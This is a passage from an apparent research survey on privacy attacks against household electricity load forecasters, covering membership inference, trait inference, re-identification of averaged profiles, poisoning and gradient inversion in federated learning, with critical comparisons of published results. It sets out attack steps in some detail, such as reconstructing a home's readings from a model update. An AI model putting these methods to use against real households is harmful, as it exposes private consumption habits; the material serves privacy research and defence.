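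Two of the six signals come from Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models*. They reasoned that a forecaster will reproduce the trend and regular cycles of a series especially well if it trained on that series. To measure trend, they fitted a smooth curve, a low-degree polynomial, to the actual values and another to the forecast, and compared the coefficients. To measure seasonality, they compared the coefficients of a Fourier transform, which splits a series into cycles of different lengths.

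The experiments tested six forecasters on two medical datasets, EEG and heart recordings (ECG). The attack was trained on 450 known members and 450 known non-members of the forecasters' training data. This is a worst case that suits an audit, since few outsiders would know who was in that data. The table gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, for forecasts five steps ahead. The "new signals" columns show the best result from trend, seasonality or both. PatchTST is a transformer, and DLinear is a simple linear model.

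| Forecaster | EEG, squared error | EEG, new signals | ECG, squared error | ECG, new signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 18% | 44% | 2% | 2% |
| TimesNet | 2% | 8% | 3% | 36% |
| PatchTST | 7% | 63% | 34% | 99% |
| DLinear | 3% | 7% | 1% | 3% |

The new signals often helped the attacker a great deal, but the benefit varied with the forecaster and the data. DLinear, which has only about 800 parameters, leaked little on either dataset, while PatchTST, which has three million, leaked the most on the ECG data. However, the much smaller LSTM leaked more than PatchTST on the EEG data when the attacker used squared error, so size doesn't fully explain the differences.

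Johansson and Olsson could not reproduce such strong results. In their tests, the attack that Koren and colleagues used was barely better than guessing. They suspect that the earlier forecasters had overfitted, because those forecasters had much larger errors on new data, but they note that the two papers may have measured error on different scales. In their own attacks on electricity forecasters, trend was usually among the weakest signals. RMIA achieved its best customer-level result, 73%, with seasonality, compared with 59% with mean absolute error, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

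### Household traits from one home's forecaster

Membership inference requires the household's readings. *A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy* (Aly, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who has no readings and wants to know what the residents are like. The attacker targets a personalised forecaster, which a company trains on one home's consumption, for example to spot faulty appliances. The attacker already knows whose forecaster it is, so there is no membership to infer.

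The attacker needs consumption data from other homes whose residents have answered questions about themselves. The method has four steps:

1. Train a separate forecaster for each of these homes.
2. Give each forecaster random numbers as its past readings, feed its forecast back in as the next input, and repeat many times. The final output, called a signature, reflects the consumption pattern that the forecaster has learned.
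3. Train a classifier to predict a trait, such as whether children live in the home, from the signatures.
4. Produce signatures from the target's forecaster in the same way, and classify them.

Aly and colleagues tested this on half-hourly data from 4,233 homes in an Irish smart meter trial. The attacker had data from 80% of the homes and targeted the other 20%. The attacker knew the targets' forecasters were LSTMs, but not their size or training settings. The researchers kept each forecaster smaller than the data it trained on, so that it couldn't simply store the readings. They compared the attack with a similar classifier that used the readings themselves. The table gives the AUC for each trait.

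| Trait | From the forecaster | From the raw readings |
|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Has children | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Main earner is retired | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Has a games console | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Cooks with electricity | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Has a desktop computer | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Age of house | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Type of house | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Precision (the share of the attack's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of homes with a given trait that the attack identifies) both averaged about 65%. The classifier that used the raw readings scored four to five points higher, and guessing would score 50%. Aly and colleagues calculated both measures separately for each answer, such as "yes" and "no", and averaged them, which makes the results for uncommon traits look more reliable than they are. About 19% of the homes had a single occupant. Judging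 from the published averages, the attack was right roughly half the time when it labelled a home as single-person. That is much better than chance but too unreliable for conclusions about a particular home.

Aly and colleagues conclude that companies should protect a forecaster as carefully as the data it was trained on, and their evidence supports this for personalised forecasters. In their most striking comparison, the forecaster's AUC for desktop computers is only one point from that of the raw readings, but even the raw readings reveal desktop computers poorly. For retirement, the difference is ten points. The attack also wouldn't work in the same way on a forecaster trained on thousands of homes, because its signature would reflect their combined habits.

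### Averaged meter profiles

A company could try to protect households by averaging their readings before it trains a forecaster or shares the data. In microaggregation, it groups $k$ homes with similar consumption and replaces each home's readings with the group's average. In 2025, Radovanovic and colleagues tested whether an attacker could work out which group a household belonged to from the published averages, rather than from a forecaster.

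The attacker has the group averages and a second dataset that lists each home's readings under a code instead of a name, and may also include details such as income or household size. The attacker cuts every profile into weeks and uses a neural network to reduce each week to 48 numbers. For each of a home's weeks, the attacker finds the most similar weeks in the group averages and takes a majority vote of their groups. A second vote across the home's 51 weeks decides its group.

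With 1,000 London homes in groups of five, there are 200 groups, so a random guess at a home's group is right 0.5% of the time. The attack was right for over 40% of homes, more than 80 times the rate of chance. With groups of ten, it was right for under 30% of homes, less than 30 times the rate of chance. Larger groups reduced the attacker's advantage further.

Forecasts become somewhat less accurate as the groups get larger. Radovanovic and colleagues trained forecasters on group averages and tested them on individual homes. As the groups grew from 5 homes to 200, the best model's mean absolute error rose about 13%, from about 0.110 to 0.124 kWh per half-hour. Grouping similar homes keeps the averages useful for forecasting, but it also preserves the patterns that the attacker relies on.

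The test favoured the attacker because every home in the second dataset belonged to one of the groups. In practice, an attacker would also have to rule out homes that belong to none of them.

The risk also varied from home to home. One household had unusual dips in consumption in late March, mid-July and mid-August, and the attack matched it to the right group at every group size. The attack failed to match another household, which used more electricity in winter, as many homes do, and had no other distinctive pattern.

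## How adversarial examples and adversarial training expose training data

The membership attacks in the last section used a forecaster's errors on ordinary inputs. An attacker can also alter the inputs and measure how the output changes. Adversarial training, which makes a model harder to manipulate, can make its training data easier to recognise. An attacker who adds false records to the training data can make other people's records easier to recognise too. Almost all the evidence comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Forecasters output numbers, so some of these results may not carry over.

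### Altered inputs as probes

An image classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest. Training raises the score of the correct category on the training pictures, so a network that has memorized some of them is unusually confident on those pictures. Perturbing a memorized picture lowers its score, and the way the score falls can show that the network memorized it.

Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, built a membership test on this idea. For a picture $x$, they find a small perturbation $\varepsilon$ that changes the label. They then move from $x$ to $x + \varepsilon$ in $N$ equal steps and add up the changes in the top score:

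$$\mathcal{L}_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left|\gamma(t_k) - \gamma(t_{k-1})\right|, \qquad \gamma(t) = \text{top score at } x + t\varepsilon$$

If the total change in the top score exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the picture was in the training data. Suppose the score falls steadily from 0.99 to 0.50 for one picture and from 0.80 to 0.50 for another. The totals are 0.49 and 0.30. If the two perturbations are the same size, an attacker who measured only their size would miss this difference.

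They tested the attack on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. It had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for an earlier attack that used the size of the perturbation, so neither did much better than guessing, which gives 0.5.

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, count the steps an attack needs to change a picture's label and flag pictures that need many as likely training data. The method works with different kinds of access to the model. The table gives its AUC for the DenseNet network on CIFAR-10.

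| What the attacker can see | Number of steps | Size of perturbation | Best method without perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.718 | 0.697 | – |
| Labels and scores | 0.752 | – | 0.695 |
| The whole model | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.699 |

On one network trained on a different set of pictures, however, checking the model's loss did slightly better than counting steps (0.710 against 0.701). Xue and colleagues' explanation is also questionable. They say that training pictures lie closer to the point where the label changes, but this would normally mean fewer steps, and earlier attacks rely on training pictures lying farther from that point.

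The main advantage is speed. Testing one picture took between 33 milliseconds and 4 seconds, while training a single shadow model took half an hour. But Xue and colleagues compared their method only with other attacks that need no shadow models, so their results don't show whether probing would add anything to the likelihood-ratio attack, which is the stronger standard.

A more recent attack has better results but needs full access to the model. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) probes the model's internal representations to construct a new image, then passes that image to an existing membership detector. This raised the detector's AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88 on several image datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found more than ten times as many training images as strong earlier attacks.

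### What a probe could add for a forecaster

Because a forecast has no label to flip, an attacker could instead measure how much a small perturbation increases the forecast error, and guess that records where the error grows less were used in training. For a linear forecaster, this would reveal nothing beyond the original error, which one ordinary query would show, because the worst perturbation of a given size raises the absolute error by the same amount on every record. Perturbing records can help only if the forecaster is nonlinear and its slopes near the training records differ from its slopes elsewhere. This is plausible for a large neural network that has fitted a few homes very closely, but less plausible for a small network.

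Probing also helps most against a classifier that gives only labels, because the attacker has little other information. A forecaster always outputs numbers, so an attacker who holds a household's readings can compare them with the forecast directly.

Someone could also use perturbations to fool a membership test. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) shows that small changes can make pictures from outside the training data look like training data, which undermines privacy audits. The changes push each picture into a region where the model is abnormally confident. The model's gradient with respect to the picture shrinks along the way, and an auditor could look for this to detect the manipulation.

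A forecaster would probably be easier to fool. A record includes the readings that the forecaster tries to predict, so anyone who can query the forecaster could move those readings towards its forecast and make the error as small as they liked. A household could do this to accuse a company of using its data without permission. An auditor would need a separately stored copy of the original readings to detect the change.

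### The 2019 tests of adversarial training

Adversarial training optimises a model to give stable predictions around each training example, but this stability may not extend to new ones. Each training example therefore has more influence on the finished model, which makes the example easier to identify as training data.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested this on image classifiers, comparing ordinary training with six robust methods. Three attack the model during training, as in the four-step procedure described earlier. The other three calculate a guaranteed limit on the damage a perturbation can do and train the model to keep it low.

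The attacker guesses that a picture was in the training data if the model's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. Song and colleagues added two versions of this attack for robust models. One measures the confidence after the picture is adversarially perturbed, and the other uses the guaranteed worst-case confidence. Half of the pictures used to evaluate the attack came from the training data, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The table shows the share of correct guesses for whichever version of the attack worked best. Yale Face has 2,414 photographs of 38 people, and Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 small pictures of clothing.

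| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Guaranteed, by duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Guaranteed, by abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | – |
| Guaranteed, by interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | – |

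All six methods made the training pictures easier to identify on Yale Face, but the three methods with guarantees made them harder to identify on Fashion-MNIST. Song and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, as these models correctly classified fewer than 90% of their own training pictures and so had memorized little. These three methods needed too much computation for the large network used on all of CIFAR-10. When the researchers used the duality method to train a smaller network on a fifth of the pictures, the share of correct guesses about which pictures were in the training set rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%.

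More protection generally meant more leakage. On CIFAR-10, the share of correct guesses against the model trained with projected gradient descent rose from 66.5% to 72.4% to 75.7% as the perturbation budget doubled and doubled again. It also rose with the share of training pictures that the researchers perturbed:

| Share of training pictures perturbed | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 57.4% |
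| Half | 67.2% |
| Three quarters | 72.2% |
| All | 75.7% |

The model's accuracy under attack shows the reason. It correctly classified 96% of its perturbed training pictures but only 47% of perturbed new ones. The researchers also removed 60 training pictures, ten at a time, and retrained. The robust model's confidence in the missing pictures changed more than the ordinary model's did, which supports the idea that each picture had more influence on the robust model.

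These experiments are seven years old, and they favour the attacker because Song and colleagues picked each threshold knowing which pictures were in the training data. They also report accuracy with members and non-members in equal numbers, which gives little indication of how many members an attacker could identify with confidence. A follow-up, *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020), found that the risk varies a great deal between records, so an average can hide a few very exposed ones. For load forecasting, these would most likely be homes with unusual habits.

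The follow-up also tested two defences against membership inference. Their designers had reported that attackers did no better than about 50–52%, but simple attacks reached 59–74%. One of the defences worked no better than stopping training early. An operator who wants to offset the privacy loss from adversarial training should therefore try early stopping before more complex defences.

Recent work has mostly repeated or extended the 2019 finding. The review *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the conflict between robustness and privacy as general, covering defences with and without guarantees, but the Fashion-MNIST results show that this claim is too strong.

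*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) studies model inversion, where an attacker uses a model to reconstruct what its training data looked like. It reports that recent defences against model inversion work because they make classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help with classification but can be erased by a small perturbation. It also introduces a training method that lets a developer trade protection against inversion directly for robustness. Model inversion is a different attack from membership inference, but the conflict between privacy and robustness is similar.

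### The gap between training and test error

When a model does much better on its training data than on new data, an attacker can exploit the gap. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) calculated how much a very simple attack gains from it. They measured the attack's success by its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

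Suppose a load forecaster has an average error of 4% on its training records and 6% on new ones, and no error can exceed 20%. The attacker looks up the error on a record, divides it by 20% and uses the result as the probability of answering "not in the training data". A record with a 10% error gets that answer half the time. On average, the attacker flags 80% of the training records ($1 - 4/20$) and 70% of the others ($1 - 6/20$), so the advantage is

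$$\frac{6\% - 4\%}{20\%} = 0.10$$

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attacker is right 55% of the time. The formula is exact for this attack, but other attacks may be more accurate.

This attack is nearly useless in practice because it would wrongly flag 70% of the households that weren't in the training data.

Yeom and colleagues also analysed regression, which includes forecasting. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the attacker knows their standard deviation on training records and on new ones, the best rule based on error size is to flag a record as training data when its error is below a cut-off. With standard deviations of 4% on training records and 6% on new ones, the cut-off is about 4.8%. The attacker flags 77% of training records and 58% of the others, for an advantage of 0.19, and is right about 60% of the time. Under this rule the advantage depends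 only on the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the standard deviation is only 5% larger on new records (4.2% against 4%), the advantage falls to 0.02.

A utility could calculate this gap for its own forecaster in minutes, but a small gap doesn't prove that the forecaster is safe. Yeom and colleagues showed that malicious training software could hide membership information in a model that performs normally on new data, where only someone who knew the secret inputs could retrieve it. Utilities that buy closed training software from a vendor have some reason for concern. The gap is also an average over all records, whereas weak evidence from single windows adds up over a household's whole history, as the last section described.

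### When adversarial training widens the gap

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, replied to Song and colleagues by proving that adversarial training can either widen or narrow the gap. The proof uses a very simple problem. Examples belong to one of two categories, and each input is normally distributed with a mean of $\mu$ in one category and $-\mu$ in the other, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A linear classifier learns from $n$ examples. The gap between test and training loss, per input, is

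$$G_{\text{ordinary}} = c_n\, e^{-n\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$$

$$G_{\text{adversarial}} = c_n\left(e^{-n(\epsilon-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-n(\epsilon+\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} - e^{-n\mu^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $c_n$ is a factor that shrinks as $n$ grows and is the same in both cases. With $\mu$, $\sigma$ and the cap on the weights all set to 1, the formulas give these gaps:

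| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial, budget 0.5 | Adversarial, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.479 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.192 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.071 | below 0.001 |

With the small budget, adversarial training widens the gap once there are two examples. More data narrows the gap for both adversarial and ordinary training, but much faster for ordinary training. With the large budget, adversarial training almost removes the gap.

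The large budget is unrealistic, though, because it is big enough to turn a typical example of one category into a typical example of the other. Hayes acknowledges this and says the paper is about privacy and the training procedure, not whether such perturbations make sense.

Hayes then tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 categories, using a realistic budget. With only 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 training pictures, the adversarially trained networks were harder to attack than the ordinary ones. As the training set grew, the risk fell more slowly with adversarial training than without it, so on the full dataset the adversarially trained networks leaked more, which agrees with the 2019 results. The gap usually predicted the attack's success well, and Hayes attributes the few exceptions to weak attacks.

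The image results therefore suggest that adversarial training would cause the largest relative increase in a utility's privacy risk when the utility has plenty of data, which is also when the absolute risk is lowest.

Simple forecasters may fare better. For a linear forecaster, adversarial training acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which normally reduces overfitting. In the electricity test by Liu, Park and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the forecast error even without an attack, probably by reducing overfitting, which would usually narrow the gap between training and test error. In Xu and Teng's test, it raised the forecast error. A higher test error alone doesn't show whether the gap widened or narrowed, because the training error may have risen just as much.

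### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

In the attacks so far, the attacker has no influence on the model's training. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can add some records to the training data once and then query the trained model. The attacker's goal is to find out whether somebody else's record was in the data, not to damage the model's predictions.

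The attacker wants the presence of the target record in the training data to make as much difference as possible. Adding copies of the record wouldn't help, because the model would then fit it well whether or not the original was there. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that takes a majority vote among the most similar training examples. The attacker adds examples that split the vote evenly, so that the target, if present, casts the deciding vote. For this classifier the attack is always right. Neural networks don't have exact ties like this, but false records that contradict the target have a similar effect, because they turn an ordinary record into an outlier.

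The measured effects were large, although none of the experiments involved forecasting:

| Attack | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training pictures identified, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 7% | 59% |
| False-positive rate when identifying half of the training pictures | 24% | 0.05% |
| Median guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number in a language model's training text | 9,018 | 230 |

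The first result required eight false images per target, about 0.02% of the training data. For the text result, the attacker added 64 sentences. Records that were originally the hardest to identify lost the most privacy, so a household could not rely on having ordinary habits to protect its privacy.

Tramèr and colleagues also studied an attacker who supplies up to half of the training data to expose everyone else's. The poisoned data cut the error rate of membership inference by a factor of eight. Two companies that train a model together can use cryptography to hide their data from each other. Even if the cryptography works as intended, one company can choose data that makes the finished model leak the other's. Differential privacy would still protect the other company's customers, because its guarantee holds for any training data, including poisoned data.

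The same thing could happen with a forecaster that predicts a home's next reading by averaging the readings that followed the five most similar stretches in its training data. Suppose the next reading was 1.0 kWh for the target home and 1.1 kWh for the other four. The forecast is 1.08 kWh if the target's record is present and 1.10 kWh if a fifth home at 1.1 kWh takes its place, a difference of 0.02 kWh that would be hard to notice. Now suppose the attacker adds five false records, each with a next reading of 2.0 kWh. Four of them copy the target's earlier readings exactly, and the fifth differs slightly. If the target's record is present, the forecaster averages it with the four copies and predicts 1.8 kWh. If it is absent, the fifth false record takes its place and the forecast is 2.0 kWh, so the difference is now 0.2 kWh, ten times as large.

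To do this, an attacker would need a good idea of the target's readings and a way to get false records into the training data. The second is easier to meet than it sounds, because customers already supply some of that data through their meters. However, the attack in the table targets one record at a time, so testing 10,000 households at eight per household would take 80,000 false records in total. Tramèr and colleagues also did not try to hide their false records, and screening for outliers might remove many of them.

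*What Really is a Member?* (2025) argues that an attacker can make membership tests unreliable by poisoning the training data. An audit of a forecaster trained on data that outsiders could alter might therefore overstate or understate how much the forecaster leaks.

### A test on load forecasters

No published study seems to have tested how adversarial training changes membership inference against a load forecaster, or to have tried perturbation-based probes or poisoning for this purpose. The closest is by Johansson and colleagues, who attacked ordinarily trained forecasters with ordinary queries. The image results alone cannot show whether a household's risk would go up or down.

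Their method is a good starting point for an experiment that could settle the question. The Irish trial that Aly and colleagues used has readings from 4,233 homes. A researcher could train a model on 1,000 of them and keep about 3,000 as non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean that about three homes were wrongly flagged as members.

The researcher would then vary three things:

- **The perturbation budget.** Four settings would do, for example 0%, 2%, 5% and 10% of each reading, with the same network and the same rule for stopping training.
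- **The number of training homes.** Forecasters trained on 20, 200 and 1,000 homes would show whether the crossover that Hayes found for images also appears for households.
- **The type of regularization.** A forecaster with an ordinary penalty on its weights, tuned to match the accuracy of the adversarially trained one, would show whether any change in leakage comes from robustness or just from a simpler fit.

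The attacker's shadow models should go through the same adversarial training as the real forecaster, since an attacker who knew about the defence would do this. The likelihood-ratio attack can already combine several signals, so the researcher could test whether adding the error under a perturbation to the ordinary error helps. The researcher would mainly report the share of homes identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, alongside the gap between training and test error. If the two rise and fall together, utilities could monitor the gap as an easily computed warning sign.

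Training 64 shadow models for each of the twelve combinations of budget and size requires 768 models before any repeats. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Both are manageable for the small networks that load forecasting normally uses.

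## Federated load forecasting: false updates and reconstructed readings

To train a load forecaster in the usual way, a utility first collects every household's readings. Federated learning leaves the readings in the home and collects changes to the model instead. A round of training has four steps:

1. The utility's server sends the current parameters to the smart meters, or to a small computer in each building.
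2. Each meter trains the model on its own readings, for one step or for many.
3. Each meter sends back its update, which is the change that training made to the parameters.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

With $K$ meters, current parameters $\theta$ and an update $\Delta_k$ from meter $k$, the new model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

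The server repeats this until accuracy stops improving.

Utilities have several reasons to use federated learning. Local grid operators need forecasts for individual connections, but *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that European data-protection law restricts the pooling of household readings. *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) mentions public opposition to smart meters. According to *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* (Zhang, Rath and colleagues, 2024), the owners of solar panels and batteries may also not trust a utility with data that reveals how their systems work.

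### From an update back to the readings

The readings stay in the home, but the meter calculates its update from them, and sometimes the server can reverse the calculation. Suppose a forecaster predicts the next hour's consumption from the last two, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and a constant of zero. A home used 0.4 and 1.2 kWh, so the forecast is 0.8 kWh, and the home then used 0.9 kWh. If the meter trains on this one example by reducing the squared error, its gradient has three parts:

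- For the constant, twice the error: $2 \times (0.8 - 0.9) = -0.2$.
- For the first weight, that number times the first reading: $-0.2 \times 0.4 = -0.08$.
- For the second weight, $-0.2 \times 1.2 = -0.24$.

This gradient describes how the error changes with the parameters, whereas evasion attacks use the gradient with respect to the inputs. The server divides the second and third numbers by the first and gets 0.4 and 1.2, the home's exact readings. It can then work out the forecast, and half of the first number is the error, so it also learns that the home used 0.9 kWh in the next hour.

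If the meter averages the gradient over two examples, and the second has readings of 0.2 and 0.6 kWh followed by 0.1 kWh, the same division gives 0.1 and 0.3 kWh, which match neither example. With larger batches and deeper networks, the attacker usually has to search for the readings using gradient inversion. The attacker starts from made-up readings, calculates the update they would have produced, and adjusts them until that update matches the one the meter sent.

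The search can succeed because an update contains so many numbers. The simplest network that Meijer and colleagues attacked predicts 96 quarter-hour readings from the previous 96. It has about 16,600 parameters, so a meter that trains on one example sends about 16,600 numbers calculated from only 192 readings.

### TS-Inverse

Earlier gradient inversion attacks targeted mostly image classifiers, and Meijer and colleagues adapted the idea to forecasting. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the rules of federated learning but tries to learn what it can from the updates. It knows the network, the batch size and each meter's individual update, and it has similar data of its own. It looks for the readings $S_1, \dots, S_T$ that minimise

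$$\left\|\nabla(S) - \nabla_{\text{sent}}\right\|_1 + \frac{\lambda_P}{T-p}\sum_{t=1}^{T-p}\left|S_t - S_{t+p}\right| + \lambda_T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|S_t - \ell_t\right| + \text{range penalty}$$

The first term is the total absolute difference between the gradient that the candidate readings would produce and the gradient the meter sent. The second favours readings that repeat after $p$ steps. With electricity examples two days long, $p$ can be a day but not a week. The third favours readings close to $\ell_t$, a straight line fitted through them. For the range penalty, the attacker trains a second network on its own data to predict each reading's likely range from a gradient. The $\lambda$ values weight the terms.

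Attacks that reconstruct images usually favour smooth results, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Household load jumps whenever a kettle switches on, and Meijer and colleagues found that a smoothness penalty made reconstructions of past readings worse.

Many image attacks also compare only the directions of the two gradients. In the two-reading example, doubling the forecast error doubles all three parts of the gradient and leaves its direction unchanged, so an attacker who ignores size can't tell how large the error was or what the home used next. In the experiments, such attacks often recovered the past readings well but got the next day's badly wrong.

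The next table covers London homes, with one training example per update. The error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 2 at worst, and 0.2 means the readings are roughly 20% off. The temporal convolutional network uses filters that reach far back in time. It also randomly switches off some of its neurons during training, and the attacker has to guess which ones.

| Network | Past day, best earlier attack | Past day, TS-Inverse | Next day, best earlier attack | Next day, TS-Inverse |
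|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Convolutional | 0.027 | below 0.0001 | 0.006 | below 0.0001 |
| Temporal convolutional | 0.743 | 0.194 | 1.079 | 0.106 |

Meijer and colleagues summarise TS-Inverse's improvement over earlier attacks as two- to tenfold, but that is only a rough guide. Against the fully connected network, the earlier attacks were already almost perfect, so further improvement makes no difference to the household. Against the temporal convolutional network, the error on past readings fell by a factor of between 1.4 and 3.8, depending on the dataset. This improvement matters because, on the London data, the earlier attacks failed and TS-Inverse reconstructed a recognisable day of readings.

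The attack did much worse against gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs. When a GRU processed the past readings and a fully connected layer produced the forecast, the attacker could still recover the next day's readings but not the past ones. When GRUs did both, the attacker recovered only the general trend. Meijer and colleagues attribute this to the GRU's gates, which discard information, so many different histories lead to the same internal state.

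Mapping many histories to the same state can't fully explain why the GRU resisted reconstruction, because the fully connected network also does this when it compresses 96 readings into 64 numbers, and the attack reversed it almost perfectly. Weight sharing may matter more. A fully connected network has separate weights for each reading, while a GRU applies the same weights at every time step, so its gradient adds up contributions from the whole day, much as a batch adds up examples. The attack's search may also have failed to find a reconstruction that a better search could find. Meijer and colleagues show these results as plots of a few examples, without error figures, so a utility shouldn't treat a recurrent network as a privacy safeguard.

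### Larger batches and longer local training

A meter that trains on one example at a time is the easiest target. Meijer and colleagues repeated the attack on the temporal convolutional network with more examples per update, leaving out the period, trend and range terms:

| Examples per update | Portuguese sites, past day | Portuguese sites, next day | London homes, past day | London homes, next day |
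|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | below 0.0001 | 0.208 | below 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.471 | 0.095 | 0.278 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.554 | 0.131 | 0.777 | 0.539 |

The extra terms recover some of the lost accuracy. With four examples from the Portuguese sites, they cut the error on the past day from 0.515 to 0.124. For the London homes, the best setting of the period term alone cut it only from 0.603 to 0.467 and did not reduce the error on the next day. The difference makes sense if the Portuguese sites are mostly large customers, as seems likely, because a business's daily use is more regular than a family's. These figures average only two runs, and the researchers picked the best settings by comparing the results with the true readings, which a real attacker couldn't do.

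Batches in practice are much larger than four. Sievers and colleagues, for example, used 256. Work on classifiers suggests that large batches give less protection than these figures imply. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) describes an attack that starts from the division in the two-reading example. In many networks, a first-layer neuron responds to some examples and stays at zero for the others. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's gradients gives the example exactly. The attacker then calculates that example's contribution to the whole update and subtracts it. If that example was one of two that activated another neuron, the attacker can now recover the second in the same way, and so on.

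The table shows the share of a batch that an honest-but-curious server recovered from a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer.

| Data | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Smartphone motion sensors | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Motion-sensor records are probably the closest of these to meter readings. A dishonest server recovered the motion-sensor records in full, at batch sizes up to 512, by altering the first layer's constants before sending out the model.

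Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested their attack only on classifiers, and it doesn't work on every forecaster. It needs a particular kind of neuron, which Meijer and colleagues' fully connected network doesn't have. It can also extract at most one example per neuron. The simpler forecaster in Sievers and colleagues' study has 32 neurons per layer, so the attack could extract at most 32 of its 256 examples. If each example covers a different day, those 32 would still reveal about a month of a household's electricity use. The attack extracts the most unusual examples first, which for a home would probably be the days when the residents were away or had guests.

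Training for several steps before sending an update hides more, because the server has only the starting and final parameters. In *NL-SME*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked such updates from image classifiers. Repeating the client's whole training for each guess would be slow, so their attack calculates the gradient for the candidate pictures at two points near the straight line between the starting and final parameters, averages the two gradients, and compares the direction of the average with that of the whole update.

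Reconstructions of small colour photographs didn't get steadily worse as the client took more steps. They were best after 25 steps, and the typical error was about 5% of the brightness range after 100 steps and about 6% after 250. Most of these tests used untrained networks, though, and the attacker already knew the correct label for every picture. In load forecasting the "label" is the next day's consumption, which is part of what the attacker wants to find out. An attack that compares only directions would also have trouble recovering it, for the reason already given. So extra local steps don't reliably protect training data, but a utility can't use these image results to estimate how much of a household's daily consumption would leak.

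### Poisoned load histories

Federated learning keeps readings away from the server, so the server cannot check them. A utility that stores load histories centrally can at least use robust regression, such as the method Song and Wang (2025) propose in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*.

Their regression splits each record's error $r$, the gap between the recorded load and the model's estimate, into a part it attributes to tampering and a part the model still has to explain. For a threshold $c$, the part attributed to tampering is

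$$z = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |r| \le c \\ r - c^2/r & \text{if } |r| > c \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 100 MW, a record that is 50 MW off counts in full. Above the threshold, larger errors count for less, so an error of 200 MW is treated as 50 MW and an error of 1,000 MW as only 10 MW. The method doesn't reduce the influence of false records below the threshold, and it works best when false records have larger errors than ordinary ones. Song and Wang note that deliberate attacks may corrupt a larger share of the data than many robust methods can tolerate.

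Neither their test nor Luo, Hong and Fang's benchmark includes an attacker who designs the changes to do as much damage as possible.

### Poisoned updates

A federated server receives model updates instead of records, so it cannot clean the training data. Suppose ten meters each send a change to the same parameter. Nine send 5, and the tenth, which an attacker controls, sends 55. The average is 10, so the attacker has doubled the change. Plain averaging does not limit what the attacker can send. A malicious participant can also use false data to expose other people's records, as in the poisoning experiments on membership inference.

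Sievers and colleagues measured the damage an attacker could do to forecasts of load, solar output and net demand (load minus solar). They used half-hourly data from 20 Australian homes, split into pairs. One home in each pair belonged to the attacker, who altered its past readings before training, either by adding random noise or by using a small network trained to find the changes that most mislead a substitute forecaster. The paper calls this a generative adversarial network. The next table shows the rise in root mean squared error for the honest homes. The scale limits the size of the changes to the normalised readings. If those readings ran from 0 to 1, the largest setting allows a change of 90% of the range between the lowest and highest reading.

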